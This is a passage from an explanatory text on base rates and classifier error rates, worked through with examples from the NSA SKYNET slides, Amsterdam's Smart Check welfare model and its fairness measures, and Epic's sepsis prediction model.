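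An institution can also use Bayes' rule to set its performance goal. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90%, and the institution wants nine in ten flags to be correct. Among 100,000 people, the system will catch 90 true cases, so it can raise only 10 false flags among the 99,900 others, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. By the rule of three, the institution would have to test the system on about 30,000 non-cases without a single false flag to show that the rate is that low.

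An institution that has checked a random sample of its own flags can estimate directly what share of them are correct, without Bayes' rule. It needs the rule when its only test results come from somewhere else, or when the base rate has changed since the test.

### Two early warnings to institutions

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier above fails this standard, because a clinic that flags nobody makes more correct decisions than one that uses it. Meehl and Rosen complained that research on such tests almost never reported base rates, so clinics could not tell whether a test would meet the standard.

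Their standard is often too strict, because it counts a miss and a false flag as equally bad. At that base rate, the classifier is still better than flagging nobody if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false flag.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made a similar argument about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions, so the base rate is 0.002%. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

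Sensitivity made much less difference. In the first case, lowering it from 100% to 70% reduced the share of alarms that were correct only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for such software, and he expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false. The network was hypothetical, and his evidence about staff came from studies of power stations and factories. But the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, so a developer who advertises higher sensitivity may be improving the less important number.

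### Do trained people allow for the base rate?

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 20 final-year students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior physicians at Harvard Medical School for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that almost half answered 95%. The average answer was 56%, and only 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer of 2%.

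The question didn't give the test's sensitivity, so people had to assume that the test catches every case. The omission cannot excuse the high answers, because any lower sensitivity would push the correct answer below 2%. The wording might excuse some of them, since anyone who thought "false positive rate" meant the share of positive results that are wrong would have been right to answer 95%. Still, a hospital whose doctors misread the term that way will make the same mistake about its patients.

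In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, Eddy (1982) used a problem that asked doctors how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, given a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. About 95 in 100 doctors said around 75%, but the correct answer is 7.8%. Their answers were close to the sensitivity, which suggests that many had confused the share of cancers that test positive with the share of positive tests that are cancers.

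Gigerenzer calls Eddy's study informal in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, but he and his colleague Hoffrage found the same problem in more systematic experiments with German doctors. The doctors' answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and 90% was the most common, so a patient's prospects would have seemed to depend on which doctor she asked.

People use base rates in some situations and ignore them in others. Tversky and Kahneman describe a puzzle in which 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue cab caused an accident. The chance that the cab was blue is 41%, but people typically answer 80%. In another version, the two companies are the same size, but green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. The typical answer then falls to 60%, although the calculation is the same. Tversky and Kahneman argue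 that people use a base rate if it suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers at the green company, and discard it if it looks like a mere statistic. An official reviewing a flagged claim may discard the base rate too, because the flag is about this claimant and the rarity of fraud seems to be about everybody else.

### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, blamed much of the difficulty on percentages. They restated Eddy's problem in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, a calculation that takes one addition and one division.

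Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted 15 problems twice, a week apart, in different formats. An answer counted as correct only if the student's written working was also correct. The students got 16% of the problems right when they had the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate as percentages, and 46% when they had the same information as counts.

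Counts seem to help doctors about as much. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, earlier research found that doctors solve only about 10% of such problems when given percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that the figure was 46% with counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, counts raised the figure for medical students from 7% to 45%. Training can do more. After Gigerenzer gave about 150 gynaecologists a one-hour lecture, the share who understood what a positive mammogram means rose from 21% to 87%, though the result does not show how long the improvement lasted.

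Later research has found that counts help, but that most people who receive them still get the answer wrong. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many people who received counts turned them back into percentages before starting the calculation.

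Researchers also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think the human mind evolved to learn from events it could count. Others argue that counts help because they show which groups are part of others, and that a good diagram would do the same. Fenwick and colleagues point out that training, diagrams and mathematical skill all improve people's answers even when the problem uses percentages. Whichever explanation is right, an institution can work out once what share of flagged people have the condition and print it beside every flag, for example "about 1 in 12 people with this flag has the condition".

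People still make this mistake. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 doctors and 56 students eight problems stated in percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, and the doctors did not do significantly better than the students. The 19 senior doctors did better than the 11 junior ones, but the groups are so small that this finding is tentative. Hefter and colleagues warn that textbook problems leave out most of what happens in a clinic. A doctor who gets the mammogram problem wrong may still know from experience that most women she recalls turn out to be healthy, but an official with a newly installed system has no such experience.

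### SKYNET

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, shows that a false positive rate can look small until it is multiplied by the size of the population. The slides, which the agency's analysts presented in June 2012, describe an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from the movements and calling patterns of mobile phones in Pakistan.

The analysts had seven phones that belonged to known couriers. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell six of the couriers from other Pakistani phone users, and then tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this until they had held out each courier once. For comparison they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

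At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then enlarged the training data with phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%. They ran their classifiers on about 55 million phones. The slides do not estimate how many couriers there were, so the last two rows of this table assume 1,000:

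| | Original training data | Enlarged training data |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| False flags among 55 million phones | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers found, if there were 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 10% |

So even the better version would have been right about one time in ten, or about one time in 90 if there were only 100 couriers.

Some press reports gave 15,000 false flags for the better version. That is 0.008% of Pakistan's whole population, which was about 182 million. The classifier scored phones, and only those that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, so 4,400 is the better figure. (It is still a count of phones and not of people, since some people have two.)

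The rates are also uncertain. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the threshold presumably caught three or four of the couriers. If it caught four, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 25% to 84%. With 1,000 couriers, the system might have found 250 to 840 of them, and 5% to 16% of its flags would have been correct. Even these ranges assume that undiscovered couriers behave like the seven the agency already knew about.

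The false positive rate is also uncertain. Although it comes from a larger sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight. The interval around eight runs from about 4 to 16 per 100,000, or roughly 2,200 to 8,700 false flags among all 55 million phones. The assumption that every randomly chosen phone belonged to an innocent person matters less, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the sample would have contained only about two of them.

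### Was it a kill list?

In 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup wrote in Ars Technica that SKYNET might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people as terrorists, and that some might have died in drone strikes as a result. They quoted Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* repeats two of his objections, that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both.

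The first objection is right, as the interval for seven couriers shows. The second does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts tested the classifier on each courier after training it without that courier. It may apply to the random phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the analysts used separate phones for training and for measuring the false positive rate. A random forest seldom flags a phone that was labelled innocent in its training data, so reusing the training phones would have made that rate look too low.

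Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed the story, as Just Security noted, and argued that the slides described exploratory work, not a kill list. The slides support him, since they call the results preliminary, say that much remains to be done and do not mention strikes. An agency that wants to find al-Qaeda's leaders also has good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him. But the slides cannot show what the NSA did with the system afterwards, so they don't settle whether it later contributed to an attack.

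The analysts also examined the 500 highest-scoring phones, which scored well above the threshold that would have produced 4,400 false flags. The agency was already monitoring 21 of them, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one monitored phone on average. The analysts reasonably took this as a sign that they were on the right track. But 21 out of 500 is not a positive predictive value, because a monitored phone need not belong to a courier, and nobody had established who owned the other 479.

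One of the high scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also notes his employer. Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to interview insurgents, so his phone would have moved much as a courier's does. Flagging him was a mistake if the system was meant to find couriers, but arguably what the analysts wanted if it was meant to find anyone in contact with al-Qaeda. An agency can't count its false positives until it decides which of these it is looking for.

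### Getting more correct flags

An institution can raise the base rate by scoring only people at higher risk. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of a prenatal test for chromosomal conditions, which affect about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42. With the same test, 2% of positive results are correct at age 20 and 34% at age 42.

Suppose the NSA had used other intelligence to narrow its search to 500,000 phones, including those of 800 of the 1,000 couriers. At the same error rates, the better version of SKYNET would have flagged 400 couriers and 40 other people, so 91% of its flags would have been correct. But it would never have scored the other 200 couriers.

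The error rates would probably not stay the same, because people in a narrower group tend to resemble the targets more closely. In the slides, for example, an earlier, simpler method did much worse when the analysts compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region. If narrowing the search made the false positive rate ten times higher, there would be 400 false flags and half of all flags would be correct, which is still five times better than scoring everyone.

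It can be hard to decide which base rate applies, because everyone belongs to many groups. Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised a review of base-rate research for paying too little attention to how the precision of a base rate interacts with the choice of group. For a classifier, the safest rule is to take the base rate and the error rates from the same population. If fraud is more common among self-employed claimants and the classifier already gives them higher scores, an office that combines their higher base rate with the false positive rate for all claimants will count the same evidence twice.

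A second test helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. Suppose an institution uses the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity on 100,000 people at a base rate of 1%, then gives everyone it flags an equally good second test, and gives those who fail again a third:

| Tests failed | True cases left | Non-cases left | Positive predictive value | True cases caught overall |
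|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Two | 810 | 990 | 45% | 81% |
| Three | 729 | 99 | 88% | 73% |

Each test removes nine tenths of the remaining false flags but also a tenth of the true cases. The improvement depends heavily on the tests making independent errors. If the second test automatically repeated half of the first one's false flags, 5,445 non-cases would still be flagged instead of 990, and only 13% of the flags would be correct. A second classifier that used the same phone records would probably have flagged Zaidan again, whereas someone who looked up his job would have found an innocent explanation for his travels.

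The institution should report how many false flags it expects for each correct one. A rate per person scored can be more than a thousand times smaller than a rate per flag, as it is in the figures published for London's police cameras. Officials who see only the smaller number may not realise how many of the flags will be false. If the base rate is uncertain, the institution should give a range instead of a single figure. The better version of SKYNET would have produced about 9 false flags for each courier it found if there were 1,000 couriers, and about 88 if there were 100.

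## When the people tested differ from the people the system will judge

Applying Bayes' rule to a new base rate assumes that the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate will be the same in the new population as in the test. They may not be, because the two populations can differ in more than their base rates. Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias, repaired it and tested it again, but the results changed when the model began screening live applications in 2023.

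### Three kinds of shift

A classifier's error rate can change when the mix of people changes. Suppose a welfare office's classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest employees and 20% of honest self-employed people, whose income is harder to check. If 10% of the honest claimants in the test were self-employed, the overall false positive rate was 6.5%. In a district where 40% are self-employed, it will be 11%, although the classifier treats each person as before. Statisticians call this change in the mix covariate shift, if people with the same features are still as likely as before to be true cases.

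Before launch, an office can check whether the mix of claimants has changed, even if it doesn't know which claimants are honest. It can compare the features of the test cases with those of recent claims, or train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If that classifier does better than chance, the sets differ, and the features it relies on show where. If the office knows the error rate for each type of claimant, it can then recalculate the average using the new mix. It cannot do this for types of claimants who were not in the test.

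The base rate can also change while true cases and non-cases each look the same as before. A hospital might test a pneumonia system in January, when 20% of its chest X-rays show the disease, and still be using it in July, when 5% do. To find the new base rate, the hospital can check a random sample of recent scans against the reference standard. It can also run the system on recent scans without acting on the results and count the flags. If the sensitivity is 90%, the false positive rate is 10% and the system flags 14% of scans, then

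base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

This shortcut is only as good as the two error rates in it, which the number of flags cannot confirm.

Finally, the link between features and outcome can change, which statisticians call concept shift. Suppose people with two registered addresses often made mistakes in their claims, but the office then redesigned its form so that students could list a term-time address. Having two addresses is now a much weaker sign of a mistake. The features and scores may look the same as they did in the test, so comparing them may not reveal the problem. The office has to check the outcomes of some recent cases and ask its staff whether the rules, the forms or the definition of a true case have changed since it collected the training data.

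| What differs | Calibration | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of people | Should hold | Can change | Can change |
| Only the base rate | Changes | Should hold | Changes |
| The link between features and outcome | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Saying that a measure "should hold" assumes an ideal case. A classifier may be badly calibrated for people who were rare in its training data, even if nothing about those people has changed. In practice, several kinds of shift also tend to happen at once, particularly when an institution buys a system developed elsewhere, as US hospitals did with the sepsis model sold by the medical records company Epic.

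### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A change in the base rate alone is the easiest shift to correct. The calculation uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is a true one equal the base-rate odds multiplied by how much more often true cases get that score than non-cases do. If true cases and non-cases look the same as before, the second number stays the same, so

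new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half of the cases are true, and it gives someone an 80% probability of being a true case, or odds of 4. In a population where 10% are true cases, the base-rate odds are 1/9 instead of 1, so the person's odds fall to 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

The institution can correct every score in this way or move the threshold instead. Neither changes the ranking of cases, so the correction can fix a badly placed threshold but cannot make the classifier better at telling true cases from non-cases.

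### Smart Check and its training data

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations.

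Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

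The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual features. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called on the city to stop it, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

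Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed account of how the model performed. Lighthouse, a journalism organisation, wrote its own tests, which the city ran on its confidential data. The developers had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

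If the base rate was 50% in training and 7% in use, and nothing else differed, the correction goes as follows:

- The odds at the threshold are 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27.
- The base-rate odds are 1 in training and 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, in use.
- The corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096.
- The corrected probability is 0.096 / 1.096, or about 9%.

Under these assumptions, an applicant with a score of 0.56 had about a one in eleven, or 9%, chance of being worth investigating, though an official could easily read that score as "more likely than not". A 9% threshold makes sense only if missing a case worth investigating is about ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. To flag only people whose real probability was above 56%, the city would have had to raise the score threshold to about 0.94.

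The 9% figure assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training data. It also assumes a training base rate of 50%, a round figure for "more than half"; a rate of 60% would give 6% instead. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share worth investigating. If the true share was 3%, close to the Participation Council's figure for fraud, the threshold corresponded to a probability of 4%. If caseworkers were missing many cases and the true share was 15%, the probability was 18%.

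The weakest assumption is that non-cases looked the same in training and in use. The non-cases in the training data had already been investigated, so many of them had probably looked suspicious. Ordinary honest applicants look less suspicious and would probably get lower scores. A score of 0.56 would then be stronger evidence than the calculation assumes, and the real probability would be higher than 9%. The 9% figure is still a good reason to doubt the threshold, though it shouldn't be used to estimate anyone's actual risk.

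### Which errors should be equal between groups?

The city tested whether the model treated groups of applicants equally, which first required a decision about what to compare. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (share of non-cases flagged) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
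| False discovery rate (share of flags that are wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

In a post on the City of Amsterdam's research platform, city data scientists who worked on a different model, for finding illegal holiday rentals, say they treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. They borrowed the range from an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. For Smart Check, the non-Dutch figure divided by the Dutch one is 1.53 for the share flagged, 1.70 for the false positive rate, 1.29 for the share wrongly flagged and 0.84 for the false discovery rate. Smart Check would therefore meet that standard only on the last measure.

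The measures disagree because the groups had different base rates. As in Bayes' rule,

share of the group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Dividing 13.70% by 25.86% shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were non-cases, which makes their base rate 47%. The same calculation gives 60% for the non-Dutch applicants. (Both are far above 7%, which suggests that the figures come from the past investigations or a similar sample. They do not describe an ordinary month's applicants.)

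The equation also shows that two groups with different base rates cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same share of people wrongly flagged, unless the system makes no false flags at all. The false discovery rate adds a further constraint. For every correct flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) false ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate, so

false positive rate = sensitivity × base rate / (1 − base rate) × FDR / (1 − FDR)

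If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same false discovery rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Some invented numbers make the conflict easier to see. Group A and group B each have 1,000 people. In A, 200 are true cases, and the system catches 120 of them and wrongly flags 80 other people. In B, only 100 are true cases, and the system catches 60, which is the same sensitivity. The developer can choose how many people in B the system wrongly flags:

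| | False flags | False discovery rate | False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 40% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| B, with A's false discovery rate | 40 | 40% | 4.4% | 4% | 10% |
| B, with A's false positive rate | 90 | 60% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| B, with A's share wrongly flagged | 80 | 57% | 8.9% | 8% | 14% |
| B, with A's share flagged | 140 | 70% | 15.6% | 14% | 20% |

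Each row for group B matches group A on one measure and differs on the other three. More of the measures could match if the sensitivities differed, but then the system would miss a larger share of true cases in one group than in the other.

The arithmetic rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate classifier could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Its claim does fit what happened to Smart Check. Non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false discovery rate, so removing false flags from that group would narrow the first gap and widen the second.

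### Why the city chose the share wrongly flagged

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing models for bias, contains a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. The first question is whether fairness concerns who is selected or who suffers from errors. For errors, the next questions are whether the developers trust the labels and whether the intervention punishes or helps people. For a punitive intervention, the last question is whose treatment matters most. The tree leads to the share of the group wrongly flagged if the answer is everyone in the group, the false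 discovery rate if it is the people flagged, and the false positive rate if it is the people who should have been left alone.

The handbook adds a practical argument for the city's choice. To calculate the share wrongly flagged, an office needs to know only which flags were wrong and how many people are in the group. Calculating the false positive rate also requires checking people the model did not flag.

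But wrongly flagging the same share of each group can still burden honest applicants unequally. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in the data above. Honest applicants make up 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group, so 28% of honest Dutch applicants and 37% of honest non-Dutch applicants would face a needless investigation. Someone who thinks fairness is owed mainly to the honest would equalise these percentages, which are the false positive rates. The holiday-rental team chose that measure after working through the same tree, because it was most concerned about addresses where no investigation was warranted.

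All these measures except the share flagged also depend on correct labels. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, part of the difference in base rates would come from their bias, and the data would undercount the false flags in that group. Equality on a chosen measure also doesn't settle whether a system is lawful. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

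### The trial without consequences, and the repair

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, but their findings had no consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to test a system on realistic cases without harming anyone, but it is less good at finding misses, because the city counted the model as right about an unflagged application if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it.

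The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

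The developers then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This raised the weighted share of Western applicants labelled worth investigating and lowered the share for non-Western applicants, so the model learned a weaker link between features associated with a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating.

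Reweighting worked by the city's measure, because the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct other differences, and some of them grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, no better off.

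### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and the City of Amsterdam's research platform gives April to August. The Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry on the model, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July for the pilot and September as the end date.

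The accounts also differ on how well the model performed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. Bias had returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city's platform, summarising the final evaluation from late 2023, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that the number of false positives fell. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

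Both accounts of the model's performance could be partly right. Suppose caseworkers would have ordered 100 investigations, 50 of them needless, and the model ordered 150, of which 72 were needless. The false discovery rate would have fallen from 50% to 48%, but 22 more people would have faced a needless investigation. One of the city's stated goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives, so its summary may be referring to that rate. If it is referring to the number of people needlessly investigated, the two accounts contradict each other.

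It isn't clear what the model was compared with in either account. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. The register describes a staff member checking each flag before a full investigation, which would cover only the flagged applications. If no one reviewed every application alongside the model, the caseworkers' results came from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

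Lighthouse's figures also have limits, because the city supplied only totals and could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis. Lighthouse found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### Which shift was to blame?

The base rate probably explains many of the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low for live applicants, as the correction to 9% also suggests. The original model's figures support this conclusion. They imply that it flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and 26% of those who were not. At a base rate of 7%, it would flag about 27% of Dutch applicants, and 89% of the flags would be wrong. The true figures were probably lower, since ordinary honest applicants look less suspicious than the people in the training data, and the city had reweighted the model by then. But caseworkers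 flagged only about 7%, so the model could have flagged far less than 27% and still have flagged more applicants than they did.

The city could have found this problem before the pilot, without investigating anyone, by running the reweighted model on a few recent months of applications and counting the flags. If the model flagged many more applications than caseworkers usually did, it could not, at that threshold, meet the goal of fewer investigations.

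A higher threshold might also have improved the model's performance. In the example with 150 investigations, the model finds 78 cases worth investigating and the caseworkers find 50. If the city had investigated only the 100 applications with the highest scores, probably more than 52% of those investigations would have been justified, since high scores should be right more often than low ones. So if a pilot leads to more investigations with the same success rate, the model could still be better than caseworkers at picking out applications, but the city ran it at a threshold that defeated one of its main aims.

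The reversed bias is harder to explain, because a lower base rate alone would have worked against non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had equalised the share of each group wrongly flagged, using data where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were non-cases. The false positive rate would then have to be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If 93% of both groups were non-cases in live use, non-Dutch applicants would also be wrongly flagged about 1.3 times as often, but Lighthouse found that Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often.

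The reweighting may have overcorrected. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the new weights could work only through features associated with it. If those features were related to nationality differently among the 2023 applicants than among the people investigated earlier, a correction that suited the old data would not have suited the new. The city could have checked for such a change in the mix of people by comparing the 15 features across the two datasets, separately for each nationality group. No source reports such a comparison, so this explanation remains a guess.

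Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points and would just exclude zero. The city's description of the results as "inconclusive" may therefore be fair, although Lighthouse treats them as a reversal.

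### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced that he was ending the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this requirement. Council members agreed the following April. (Lighthouse Reports dates the project's end to autumn 2024 in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, which conflicts with its own more detailed account.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

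Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. De Zwart had advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping also meant choosing to go back to caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased.

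Berkers' objection points to a weakness in the city's standard: no sample can prove with certainty that a system does not discriminate, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. A more useful performance goal would have set a maximum difference between groups, for both the model and the caseworkers, and required a sample large enough to measure it. Even by that standard, the city had good reason not to continue the pilot as it was, because more people were facing investigations and the city could not show that the groups affected by the errors were being treated any more fairly than before.

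## Testing a bought system on local cases

Amsterdam built its own model, but most institutions buy theirs. The seller's error rates come from other institutions' patients or claimants, so a buyer can check them by running the system on its own cases before anyone acts on the results. Many US hospitals skipped this step when they installed a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

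The model comes from Epic, which supplies electronic medical records to more than half of US hospitals. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published results from 38,455 stays at their own hospital, with alerts at a score of 6:

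| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Hundreds of hospitals were already using one sepsis prediction model when a test found that it caught 33% of the patients with sepsis. Alerting on the same number of stays at random would have caught 18%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one true case. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

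### Running the system silently

In a silent test, the system scores live cases but the staff handling them never see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The group tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. It retrained the model on about 250,000 visits from 2023, then let it score every adult patient every 15 minutes for five and a half months in 2024. The test covered 198,494 visits, none of them from the training data.

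A hospital could get an answer faster from old records than from a live test, but the records may contain results that had not yet arrived when the system would have needed them. In a live test, a doctor who responds to a false sepsis alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics can help make the alert count as correct, because several definitions of sepsis require those orders.

Both live tests described below carry this risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which reports one of them, found that the sepsis rate did not change after the new alerts began. That is reassuring, although the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

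The length of the test depends on how often true cases occur. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 370 sepsis cases. If 3% of visits involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 12,300 visits, which would take about four months at 100 visits a day.

### Defining the outcome and the time window

Epic's figures for the first version were higher than Michigan's largely because they defined sepsis differently. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of them, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

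Timing can change the result even if the definition stays the same. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital in three ways, always with an alert threshold of 6:

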